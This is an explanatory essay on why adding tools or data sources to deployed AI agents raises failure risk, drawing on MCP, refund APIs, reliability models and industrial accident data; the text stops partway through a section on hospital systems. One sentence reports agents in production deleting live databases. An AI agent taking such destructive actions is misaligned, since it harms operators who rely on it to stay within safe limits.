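# Why newly added tools and data sources are a hazard for deployed AI agents

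## How agents use tools and data sources, and what changes when one is added

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. The model acts through tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call to read information or change something. One tool might look up a row in a database, and another might send an email or move money. A data source is anything that supplies the agent with information, such as a document store, a web search, a live price feed or a temperature sensor.

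The supply of agent tools has grown quickly. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, the share of use going to tools that directly modify something outside the model rose from 27% to 65%. (Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.) An operator who connects one of these tools to a deployed agent will want to know whether the agent will fail more often, for how long, and why. The answers depend on what the connection changes.

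### The agent loop

For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop might only be able to look up orders and customer records. A customer writes that a $12 mug arrived broken and asks for a refund.

*How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the steps that follow. The shop's program sends the model the customer's message and definitions of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, here the order number. The shop's program, not the model, runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model then either requests another call or writes its answer. With only its lookup tools, the agent can confirm that the order exists and pass the case to a staff member, who issues the refund.

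Now the shop adds a refund tool. The loop is the same, except that one of the requests the model can write sends money out of the shop's account.

### What the model knows about a tool

The model receives a tool's name, description and argument format, but not the code behind it. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that the company's software writes these definitions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. On the refund tool's first day, the model has only a few sentences of text and whatever it learned about refunds in training. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. Its example of a poor description is a single line, "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version adds which exchanges the tool covers, the currency of the price,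 when to use the tool and what information it leaves out.

A real refund interface shows how much those sentences have to explain. *Create a refund*, a reference page from the payment company Stripe, defines the amount as a whole number in the smallest currency unit. Refunding the $12 mug therefore takes 1200, and a model that writes 12 refunds twelve cents. The amount is optional, and a call without one refunds everything left on the charge, including anything else the customer bought in the same order. Partial refunds can repeat until the charge runs out, so an agent that loses track of its first call and tries again may refund the customer twice. Setting the optional "reason" field to "fraudulent" also adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists.

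Stripe returns an error if a refund request exceeds the amount left on the charge. The mistakes above can be silent failures, which produce wrong results without an error message, and the agent may then tell the customer that the request was handled correctly.

The shop will also have rules about who deserves a refund, and software only partly enforces such rules. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents under these conditions. Its simulated shop gives the agent a written policy and 15 tools, seven of which write to the shop's database. The tools reject some violations, such as paying with a method that isn't in the customer's profile, but allow others. In the airline version, the agent has to work out from the policy how many bags a passenger must pay for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters.

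### How tools reach the agent

Many operators now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. In July 2026, the project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

In the current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), the program that runs the agent sends a server a "tools/list" request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and argument format. When the model picks a tool, the program sends "tools/call" with the tool's name and arguments, and the server returns the result. The specification defines two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover malformed requests and unknown tools. Tool execution errors cover problems such as a date in the wrong format, and the program should show these to the model so that it can correct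 itself and retry. Neither kind covers a well-formed call that refunds the wrong amount.

A server's list of tools may change while agents are using the server. The server can then notify the program running the agent, which fetches the new list. Unless the operator has arranged to review such changes, an agent can acquire a tool that the operator never chose to add. Tool names can also clash, because a name needs to be unique only within its own server. An agent connected to two servers might find two tools called "search", and the specification advises adding a prefix to tell them apart.

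Some additions give the model very little new text to read. OpenAI's tool-search function lets the model load a tool's definition only when it needs it. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes a server with one general tool for reading data and one for writing it. These tools cover dozens of operations, including creating a refund, for which Stripe requires human confirmation. Stripe could add more operations to the write tool without lengthening the list of tools the model sees.

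### Data sources and tools that act

The US standards agency NIST held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agent tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* sorts the tools by function into perception, reasoning and action. The perception category covers internal databases, internet search and physical sensors. A second scheme classifies tools by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether they operate in a trusted environment or an untrusted one such as the open internet.

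A read-only source is safer in one respect, since it cannot move money, but what it returns goes into the conversation and influences the actions the agent could already take. Suppose the shop's agent has been issuing refunds competently for a year, and the shop then connects a courier's delivery feed. If the courier marks parcels as delivered when they reach the local depot, the agent will start refusing refunds to people whose parcels never came, even though the refund tool itself has not changed.

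*ToolGate* (2026) offers some evidence on how often wrong tool output misleads agents that answer questions about images. In 309 calls where the agent's answer was right beforehand and the tool's output was wrong, the agent's answer was wrong afterward in 43 (13.9%). The figure is rough because an automatic annotator judged which outputs were wrong. I would expect a false delivery report to mislead the shop's agent more often, because it can't see the customer's doorstep, whereas the agents in the study could check the tool's output against the image.

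### What an addition changes

The three things at stake are easier to keep apart with a little notation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an agent by the set of actions it can take, $A$, the set of observations it can receive, $O$, and the history of both so far, $H$. Write $D$ for the tool definitions in the model's context. At step $t$ the model chooses

$$a_t = \pi(D, H_t), \quad a_t \in A$$

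where $\pi$ stands for the model's way of choosing. Adding a tool can change $D$, $A$ and $O$ even though the model, and so $\pi$, stays the same.

The change in $D$ affects the most conversations, because the refund tool's definition normally appears in every one, even those about opening hours. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), the mere presence of an unneeded tool cut the share of questions that six models answered from 98.2% to 63.5%.

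The change in the action set $A$ determines how much harm a mistake can do. Stein points to agents in production that deleted live databases, which they could do only because they had tools for it. New actions also combine with old ones. An agent that can already arrange exchanges might, once it is given a refund tool, send a new mug and also refund the old one, although either step alone would have been correct.

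The new tool adds receipts, statuses and error messages to $O$, and the model has to interpret them. Stripe's sample receipt gives the amount of a ten-dollar refund in cents, as 1000, and a model that reads this as dollars could promise the customer a thousand dollars.

Different additions change different things:

| Addition to the shop's agent | Text in context | Possible actions | Observations |
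|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | New definition | Can now pay money out | Receipts and errors |
| Delivery feed with its own lookup tool | New definition | One more lookup | Delivery reports |
| New operation behind a general write tool | Little or none | Grows | New kinds of receipt |
| New supplier's records in the existing order database | None | None | Unfamiliar records |

An existing tool can also change its behaviour without any new tool being added. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two versions of the MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site. Both accept a request to create a repository that specifies only a name, but version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. When the researchers rolled a test system back from 1.4 to 1.3 while calls were waiting for release, every waiting call became a request for a public repository.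 The two versions had different descriptions, so comparing them could have revealed the change. The description of DBHub, a server that connects agents to databases, did not reveal a change in how it handled the same call. An older version altered the database in what was supposed to be read-only mode, and a newer one refused the call.

An operator who adds a tool knows it is new and can watch it. When an existing tool's behavior changes, the tool keeps its name and good record, so the operator and the model go on treating it as they did before. Interface drift is the reverse case, in which the tool behaves as before but its name, description or argument format changes. Some changes are easy to notice. For example, from December 2026 Stripe's MCP server rejects several older types of access key, and an agent that still uses one gets an error on every request.

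### What "riskier" could mean

Suppose the shop's agent fails more often once it has the refund tool. One possible reason is that the tool is unfamiliar. The failure rate, meaning the chance that the next task fails given no failure so far, would then show a transient rise and fall again as people and software adjust.

A tool is generally unfamiliar to a language model if the model has had little or no training with it. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, such as a text editor and a command line. According to the company, the models call these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job, though its guide gives no figures. The shop's refund tool is custom, so it lacks that advantage.

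An agent does not become familiar with a new tool just by using it. Jiang and colleagues point out that what an agent learns about a procedure disappears at the end of each context window, the stretch of text the model can work with at once. The thousandth refund an agent issues is therefore as new to the model as the first, unless someone has rewritten the tool's description, repaired the tool, retrained the model or stored instructions for later use. Stored instructions don't always help, though. They cite a benchmark in which curated instructions raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while instructions that the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. So if failures become less common after a tool or data source is added, repair is a more likely cause than practice.

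The simpler explanation for a lasting rise is that more can go wrong. An agent that can only read orders cannot pay out the wrong amount, but once it is able to make payments it sometimes will, however good the tool's description is. This risk remains for as long as the tool is connected.

The addition may also cause a distinct problem, which is failure in tasks that the agent already did well and that do not need the new tool. For example, customers who only want a delivery date might get an offer of a refund, or no useful answer. This problem, too, could be brief or lasting.

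Total failure counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 conversations a week, 200 of them about refunds, and failures rise from 20 a week to 35 after the addition. If the extra 15 all involve refunds, the rise is transient if they dwindle over two months with the tool still connected, and lasting if they level off at 15. If they occur in the other 800 conversations, the tool is interfering with work the agent already did, and the shop can check by hiding the tool from the agent in a random half of those conversations and comparing the two halves. Randomising also guards against being misled by other changes, since operators often make several in the same week, and by the extra failures they find in a new function because they watch it more closely.

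An experimenter can test directly whether unfamiliarity causes failures by changing only the tool's interface and keeping its function the same. If the model fails less often with an interface it knows from training, unfamiliarity caused at least some of the failures.

The lasting rise in failures is harder to judge. Before the addition, staff handled the 200 refund conversations, and their mistakes never appeared in the agent's record. Some of the apparent increase may be errors that the agent now makes in place of staff. The number of failures also doesn't reflect their severity, and fifteen wrong payments can do more harm than fifteen wrong delivery dates.

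Operators can look for problems with a new tool before exposing every customer to it. Commissioning is the period in which engineers install new equipment or a new function, check it and first put it to real use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar process for agents, in which a new tool must pass registry, protocol, policy and monitoring checks before any agent can call it. In shadow mode, the operator runs a new component on real inputs and records its outputs without acting on them. The shop's agent, for example, would draft each refund while a member of staff issued the real one. In a staged rollout, the operator first applies the change to a small share of users, tasks or permissions, such as refunds under $20 for one customer in a hundred, and expands it if the results are acceptable.

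## Theory: why failures might be most frequent soon after an addition

Shadow mode and staged rollout are temporary precautions, so they do the most good if a new tool fails most often in its first days of use. Engineers have long expected this pattern in new equipment. Reliability theory, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things work before they fail, offers two explanations, neither of which requires the agent to learn from experience.

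### The failure rate and the bathtub curve

Let $R(t)$ be the probability that a new tool gets through its first $t$ tasks without a failure, and $f(t)$ the probability that its first failure comes on the very next task. The failure rate is

$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{R(t)}$$

Suppose 1,000 shops connect the same refund tool. After some number of tasks, 800 of them have had no failure, and 4 of those 800 have their first one on the next task. Then $f(t)$ is 0.004, $R(t)$ is 0.8 and the failure rate is 0.004/0.8, or 0.005. Without dividing by $R(t)$, the tool would seem to improve over time merely because fewer shops were still without a failure.

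NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of its statistics handbook, describes the usual plot of this rate as a "bathtub" curve. The rate starts high and falls quickly, typically for several weeks to a few months, then stays roughly level for most of the product's life and climbs as parts wear out. Software has no parts to wear out, though a data source can go out of date.

Engineers often describe the falling part with the Weibull model:

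$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\left(\frac{t}{\alpha}\right)^{\gamma-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the time scale and $\gamma$ is the shape. The rate is constant when the shape is 1 and falls when it is below 1. At 0.5, the rate halves every time the number of tasks quadruples. *Hazard functions in reliability analysis*, a guide from the statistics software company Minitab, gives errors in newly released programs as an example of a falling rate. But a Weibull rate with a shape below 1 keeps falling toward zero, so it can't represent a tool whose failure rate levels off above zero. A good fit also doesn't show why the rate is falling.

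Agents usually keep using a tool after it fails, but NIST reserves "failure rate" for first failures. For a system that returns to service, NIST uses the "rate of occurrence of failures", which counts all failures per unit of time. Both rates can follow a bathtub curve, but they can also diverge, and an operator who confuses them will then conclude that reliability has improved when it has not.

### Faults that people find and repair

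*The Bathtub Curve*, a short engineering explainer, attributes the early decline to people resolving problems in the product. Software engineers have worked this idea out in some detail. In the Jelinski–Moranda model, which *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025) reviews, a program starts with $K$ faults. Each is equally likely to cause a failure, with probability $\lambda$ per task, and programmers remove it as soon as it does. The failure rate before the $i$-th failure is then

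$$[K-(i-1)]\,\lambda$$

Suppose the refund tool starts with five faults, and each causes a failure once in 1,000 tasks. The failure rate begins at 0.005 and drops by 0.001 with every repair. On average, the first failure takes about 200 tasks to appear, and the last appears 1,000 tasks after the fourth repair. If each repair succeeds with probability $p$, the rate becomes $[K-p(i-1)]\lambda$. With $p$ at 0.8, an average of one fault will remain after five failures and five attempted repairs.

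A related model by Goel and Okumoto, described in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), works with averages. Let $N$ be the expected number of faults, $\mu(t)$ the expected number of failures by task $t$, and $\varphi$ the constant rate at which each remaining fault causes a failure. New failures arise in proportion to the faults that nobody has found yet:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = \varphi\,[N-\mu(t)], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu(t) = N\left(1-e^{-\varphi t}\right)$$

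The failure rate is the slope of this curve, $N\varphi e^{-\varphi t}$. It is highest at the moment of the addition and then decays exponentially. The total never exceeds $N$.

These assumptions are too optimistic in a few ways. One is that they treat all faults as equally easy to trigger. If one fault causes a failure every 50 tasks on average and another every 5,000, the common one will almost certainly be gone after 500 tasks, but there is a 90% chance that the rare one will remain. The failure rate therefore falls steeply at first and then very slowly.

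The models also assume that people repair the cause. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, distinguishes a "minimal" repair, which returns a system to the state it was in just before it failed, from a "perfect" repair, which makes it as good as new. A shop that corrects a wrong refund by hand has made a minimal repair, because the next wrong refund is just as likely as before. A perfect repair is also less useful if new tools fail most often, since replacing a troublesome refund tool with another company's product may start the early period again.

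The failure rate keeps falling only as long as the repair work continues. In NIST's account of reliability testing, a team analyses every failure and fixes its cause, and the failure rate falls during the test. When the team stops fixing causes, the rate stays where it is. Silent failures don't prompt any repairs, because nobody knows that there is anything to fix.

### Bad integrations that drop out

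*Failure Rate*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, instead attributes the same early decline to weak units failing soon after they enter service and leaving the population, which doesn't require any unit to improve. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, make the same point about people, animals and machines. The members at highest risk tend to exit first, so the group can follow a pattern quite unlike that of any individual in it.

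To see how large this effect can be, take 1,000 integrations, each of them one operator's connection of a tool to an agent. Assume that 100 are bad and fail at 0.05 per task, perhaps because someone entered the wrong currency setting, while the other 900 fail at 0.001. Both rates are constant. The average at the start is

$$0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0059$$

After 100 tasks, about 814 of the good integrations and, on average, fewer than one of the bad ones have never failed. The failure rate among these survivors is 0.00104, more than 80% lower than the initial rate, although the reliability of each integration has not changed.

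In the example, a new integration has a 1 in 10 chance of being a bad one, and after 100 clean tasks that chance falls to about 1 in 1,400. An operator could reasonably check the tool less often after a clean start, even though the tool hasn't improved.

The fleet benefits only if operators disconnect the integrations that fail. If they leave them connected and unrepaired, the rate of all failures, not just first failures, stays at 0.0059 per task indefinitely.

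In the classic case, *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, first published in 1963), Proschan studied the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. When he pooled the times between failures, the failure rate seemed to fall, even though each plane had its own roughly constant rate. This happened because the short gaps came mostly from planes that failed often and the long gaps from planes that failed rarely. Lindqvist later fitted a more flexible model to the same data and found that the rate rose slightly with age, the opposite of the pooled trend.

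Research on AI agents faces the same difficulty, although it measures time within a single task instead of time since an addition. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Later analyses fitted Weibull curves with shapes below 1, which suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can also produce such a curve. In simulated data where the rate was constant within every task, the fitted shape was 0.53. Repeated runs of the same task show how much the tasks differ from one another, which can help separate the two explanations under assumptions that Zhao states.

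For a new tool, the simplest check is to save a set of test tasks and rerun them every few weeks on the same integrations. If people are repairing faults, individual integrations should improve on these tasks. If bad integrations are just dropping out, the remaining ones will score about the same as they did at the start.

### A transient rise and a lasting rise together

Neither explanation covers the failures that continue for as long as a tool is connected. A simple model has room for both kinds:

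$$h(t) = h_0 + a + b\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $h(t)$ is the number of failures per task in an agent that keeps working, $h_0$ is the rate before the addition, $a$ is the lasting rise, and $b$ is the initial size of the transient rise. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the transient rise fades. Its exponential form follows from Goel and Okumoto's assumptions.

After $n$ tasks, the expected number of extra failures is

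$$a\,n + b\,\tau\left(1-e^{-n/\tau}\right)$$

The second term cannot exceed $b\tau$. If $a$ is 0.0005, $b$ is 0.004 and $\tau$ is 500 tasks, the transient rise adds 2 failures in total. The total would be the same if the tool arrived with two faults, each with a 1 in 500 chance of causing a failure on any task.

| Tasks since the addition | Transient rise at that point (per task) | Transient failures so far | Lasting failures so far |
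|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0033 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.0015 | 1.3 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | almost 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | almost 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The transient rise starts at eight times the size of the lasting one, and the two are equal after roughly 1,000 tasks. By about 4,000 tasks, or a month for an agent that handles 1,000 conversations a week, the lasting rise has caused as many failures as the transient rise ever will. So even with a pronounced early peak, most of the failures that a tool causes over its working life may come after that peak. A two-week trial would address the smaller part of the problem.

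These numbers are assumptions, and $\tau$ depends on what makes the rise fade. If the delay is mostly the time an engineer needs to write a fix, it is better measured in days than in tasks. An agent with ten times the traffic would then handle ten times as many tasks before the fix arrived, and the transient rise would cause 20 failures instead of 2. This is one argument for sending only a little traffic to a new tool at first.

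A peak of this size would also be hard to see in one shop's records. The shop in the earlier example has about 20 failures per 1,000 conversations without the new tool, so it would expect 10 in the first 500, give or take 3 by chance. The addition would contribute only 1.5 more. Pooling the records of 100 shops would make the rise obvious, at about 150 extra failures on top of 1,000. But shops differ, and pooling only their first failures creates a false decline. Anyone using pooled records has to count every failure and track which integration it came from.

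### Combinations of tools

Adding the rise to $h_0$ assumes that the new tool fails independently of the others. According to NIST, the failure rates of components add if the components fail independently and any one failure brings down the system. Tools that an agent uses together don't always fail independently, as when the shop's agent both replaces and refunds the broken mug.

The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. A set of $n$ tools has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten tools make 45 pairs and an eleventh adds 10 more. The eleventh also adds 45 groups of three to the existing 120. If each new pair had a 1% chance of interacting harmfully, the chance of adding at least one harmful pair would be about 10% for the eleventh tool and 39% for the fiftieth. The real chance per pair is unknown, and most pairs are probably never used in the same task. Still, the count suggests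 that the same refund tool is riskier to add to an agent with many tools than to one with few.

Interactions could add to either kind of rise. Some will appear in the first week and be fixed, but those that need an unusual combination of requests may not appear for months.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow built a general theory of accidents on interactions like these. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines its two central terms. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to interact in unfamiliar or unplanned ways that operators may not be able to see or understand at the time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties.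 An agent that reads a courier's feed and pays a refund seconds later is tightly coupled.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions, complexity and coupling, but reject his fatalism, arguing that designers can reduce both. They argue that air traffic control is as safe as it is because its designers divided the airspace into sectors with limited, controlled handovers. An operator can similarly divide tools between agents. Splitting eleven tools between two agents, five for one and six for the other, reduces the pairs of tools that share an agent from 55 to 25, but adds a handover between the agents. Perrow's theory is mainly a reason to expect a lasting rise in accidents, and it doesn't explain why they would cluster in the first weeks after an addition.

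Machine-learning engineers had a similar idea before language-model agents existed. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, describes a principle called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When engineers add an input signal to a prediction model and retrain it, the weight the model gives to all its other signals may change.

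The mechanism doesn't carry over directly, because connecting a tool doesn't change a language model's weights, although the text it adds to the context can still disturb the model's other work. Sculley and colleagues' second warning, that even an improvement to an input can do damage, applies more directly. Suppose the courier's delivery estimates are always two days too early, and the shop has told its agent to add two days. If the courier corrects its estimates without telling anyone, the agent will start giving customers dates two days too late.

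### Additions that make failure less likely

An addition can also lower the failure rate, in which case $a$ is negative. Tools that check the agent's work and sensors that duplicate existing ones are likely examples.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and the shop adds a tool that compares each refund with the order before any money moves. If the tool catches 60% of the errors, 0.8% of refunds still go wrong. If it also blocks 0.5% of the correct refunds, the agent and tool together mishandle about 1.3% of refunds, down from 2%. The tool would make the overall error rate worse if it blocked more than about 1.2% of correct refunds. A new checking tool may also cause a temporary rise in failures, for instance if its first settings are too strict.

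NIST's handbook gives the example of a space probe whose computer has a constant failure rate and lasts 30 months on average. The probe has a 45% chance of surviving a two-year mission, or 81% with a second computer that switches on when the first one fails. The backup lowers the failure rate most in the early months, and a year into the mission the rate is still less than a third of what it would be with one computer. The system's failure rate starts near zero and climbs rather than peaking early, because the probe becomes more likely to be running on its backup as time passes.

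The calculation assumes that the two computers fail independently and the switch always works. Two delivery feeds that copy the courier's database will both be wrong when the database is wrong, so the second adds little protection. If two independent feeds disagree, the agent needs a rule for deciding which to trust.

Protective additions can cause accidents too. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Dulac and colleagues take the example from Perrow. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, precautions that add complexity "may help create new categories of accidents". As with the refund checker, a safeguard reduces failures overall only if it prevents more than it introduces.

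### When theory predicts no early peak

Failures peak early only if somebody repairs faults or disconnects bad tools after the addition. If nobody does either, and the agent's work stays the same, the failure rate rises on the first day and stays there. This is likely when most failures are silent, or when they are occasional lapses by the model that no change to the tool would prevent, such as misreading an ambiguous message one time in 500.

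Careful testing can also move the peak to before the launch. If engineers find and fix the easy faults during commissioning, customers meet only the rare ones, and the failure rate they experience may be nearly flat. A flat record after launch is therefore consistent with both excellent preparation and an operator who isn't noticing or fixing anything.

The worst period can also come long after an addition. Sculley and colleagues describe a company that changes its product numbering and, to ease the transition, feeds both old and new numbers to its model. The model keeps relying on the old numbers for some products, a problem that nothing in the first weeks would have revealed. A year later someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the predictions for those products get worse.

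People's caution can delay failures too. Staff might check every refund in the first month, catch most of the errors before they reach customers, and then stop checking because so few got through. Customers would then see more wrong refunds in the second month than in the first, even though the tool's error rate hadn't changed. Suppliers also keep updating their tools, and each update can introduce new faults and cause another temporary rise in failures, so the failure rate of an agent with many tools may never level off.

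## Engineering statistics: failures at start-up, after installation and after changes

Records from several industries can show whether failures cluster soon after an addition. The most quoted number comes from chemical plants, but it mostly describes existing equipment being restarted. Records on aircraft parts, rockets and hospital computer systems are closer to the case of a new tool.

### Start-ups in chemical plants

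The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) warns in a safety digest that process safety incidents, such as explosions and toxic releases, occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. CSB took the figure from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry-sponsored organisation. CCPS cited a 1992 list of large property losses from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan.

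The digest doesn't explain what "five times more often" measures. If start-ups caused five incidents for every one in normal operation, they would account for more than 80% of the total. Krembs and Connolly (1990), in *Analysis Shows Process Industry Accident Losses Rising*, examined an earlier edition of the same list and found that only 36 of 150 losses (24%) occurred outside normal operation, including start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance. The CCPS figure therefore probably compares incidents per hour of start-up with incidents per hour of normal operation.

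Working out such a rate requires the share of time as well as the share of incidents. If a fraction $q$ of incidents happen in a mode that takes up a fraction $s$ of the time, an hour in that mode is riskier than an hour outside it by a factor of

$$\frac{q/s}{(1-q)/(1-s)}$$

The digest also credits CCPS with the finding that most incidents happen during start-up. If the incident rate during start-up is five times the normal rate, that can be true only if plants spend more than a sixth of their time starting up. Krembs and Connolly give the example of a unit that runs for three years and then stops for a few weeks. Such a unit spends much less than a sixth of its time starting up, so the two CCPS statements can't both be true of it.

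If the plants in Krembs and Connolly's list spent 4% of their time outside normal operation, the formula gives a factor of about 7.6. This is only a rough check on the CCPS figure, because most of the 36 losses occurred in chemical and petrochemical plants, where batch production involves more frequent starts and stops.

CSB's second figure is that 50% of refinery incidents occur during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The 2010 study it credits, *Tame Your Transient Operations*, is a Chemical Processing article in which two ExxonMobil engineers explain a method for reviewing procedures. They say a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in these operations, which makes an hour of them at least nine times as risky as an hour of normal running. For the incident share, they cite a 1998 analysis by the consultant I. M. Duguid. His *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process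 Industries* (Duguid, 2008) covers a database of 1,000 major incidents, 45% of which occurred outside normal operation. That share has shown no clear trend since the 1970s.

Part of the association comes from how the categories are defined, because the ExxonMobil engineers count emergencies as infrequent events. When an operator notices a leak and starts an emergency shutdown, the plant leaves normal operation because something is already failing. Krembs and Connolly mention such losses. Start-ups alone account for a smaller share. CSB's *After Katrina* (2005) reports that three of the 38 incidents the agency had investigated since 1998 happened while continuous process equipment was starting up, though those three killed 22 people.

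*An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017), by two insurance engineers, classifies 100 fires and explosions that each cost more than $50 million. Nineteen happened during start-up and none during a planned shutdown. In 43 of the losses, a pipe, vessel or joint failed because of corrosion or a similar defect. About 31 of those 43 happened during normal operation, compared with only about five of the other 57. Eight of the start-up losses also involved defective pipes, vessels or joints, and the changing conditions exposed weaknesses that nobody had noticed while the plant ran steadily.

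### Restarts and modifications

Most of these start-ups were restarts of existing plants. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), gives several reasons start-ups are risky. Staff seldom practise the steps, many plants need manual control during start-up, and operators may be tired and under time pressure after a long shutdown. New or modified equipment is only one of the reasons listed. CCPS's *Guidelines for Process Safety During the Transient Operating Mode* cover commissioning and initial start-up in part of one of their ten chapters.

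The published examples follow the same pattern. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) repeats CSB's warning and describes four accidents, all at plants that had already been operating. At one refinery, workers restarting a unit after maintenance opened the wrong valve. Only one of the three accidents in CSB's digest followed a substantial addition. It happened at a pesticide plant in West Virginia that had installed a new control system and a replacement vessel.

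The closest equivalent for an agent is coming back online after an outage with the same tools as before, so the start-up figures are weak evidence about a new refund tool. They do suggest that the changeover itself is hazardous, since it often involves manual steps that staff rarely perform.

Figures on modified plants are more relevant but incomplete. Modifications to plant or operations played a part in 11% of the incidents that Duguid recorded for 2000–2005, and in between 4% and 13% in earlier periods. He was disappointed that the share had not fallen despite the industry's interest in management of change. In Jarvis and Goddard's sample, poor handling of a change contributed to 14 of the 100 losses. Neither source estimates how much of the equipment was new or modified, so these shares don't show whether a modified unit is riskier than an unmodified one.

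A modification can also cause an accident long after people stop thinking of it as new. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) describes a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that had added valves to a pair of heat exchangers so that staff could clean one while the other ran. The valves could also cut an exchanger off from its pressure relief. In June 2013, years after the change, hot water began to flow into an exchanger that had been out of use for 16 months. The water heated propane trapped inside, which expanded and burst the exchanger about three minutes later, killing two people.

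### Aircraft parts

In 1978, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines published a study for the US Defense Department on how the failure rate of aircraft components changes with age. They distinguished six patterns, including the bathtub curve, according to Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that only 3–4% of equipment followed the bathtub curve in three studies, by United Airlines, Broberg in 1973 and the US Navy in 1982.

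The 3–4% is a minimum for the share of equipment with an early peak in failures. A bathtub curve also needs a rise in old age, so the figure leaves out equipment that has an early peak but never wears out. Such equipment may be common. AVweb's *The Savvy Aviator #47*, a column for aircraft owners, reports that most nonstructural aircraft components don't fail mainly through wear.

The column also reports that routine overhauls can raise the failure rate of complex components, because a freshly overhauled part goes through the early period of frequent failures again. The part does the same job as before, but taking it apart and reassembling it introduces new faults.

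### New rockets

Rockets offer a clearer test because every flight is numbered and failures are hard to miss. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure*, which draws on a database of launches, puts the failure rate of first flights at 45%. By comparison, Slingshot's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* lists eight failures among 259 orbital launch attempts in 2024, or about 3%.

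A new rocket's second flight is often little more reliable than its first. In an older count of brand-new rockets since 1990, Seradata's *Maiden flights are becoming more reliable* found that 50% of first flights and 30% of second flights failed. In The Space Review's figures, experienced companies lost 33% of their first missions with a new rocket and 38% of their second, while newcomers lost 73% and 57%.

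A rocket with a significant modification, such as a new engine or upper stage, is a closer match for an established agent with one new tool than a brand-new rocket is. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) counts both kinds of rocket as new and includes only developers with at least five successful launches. Of 151 first and second flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. That is still three times the 2024 rate, though the comparison mixes decades and countries.

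Cross and Vesely, who worked for NASA, also estimated how quickly the risk falls. Their hypothetical new rocket starts with a failure probability of 0.134, which drops to 0.070 after one successful flight and 0.013 after ten. All eleven of their published values fit a simple formula, where $n$ is the number of flights so far, all of them successful:

$$p(n) = 0.134 \times \frac{1.1}{1.1+n}$$

This is also how a person should revise a weak initial guess, worth about one flight of evidence, after each success. The estimated chance of failure would fall just as much if nobody improved the rocket, just as an unchanged integration looks safer after 100 clean tasks. Engineers do fix rockets between flights, and in Cross and Vesely's launch histories failures become less common over roughly the first ten launches. But the tenfold drop in their table assumes no failures and doesn't measure how much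 the repairs helped.

### Hospital record systems

Installing new software in a hospital resembles giving a working agent a new tool, because the staff, patients and equipment stay the same. The best-known studies of such installations found opposite results.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation*, studied a children's hospital that took six days to switch completely to a computerized system for ordering drugs and treatments. They expected fewer deaths, and looked at 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%), compared with about 15 expected at the earlier rate. After adjustment for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before the change (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

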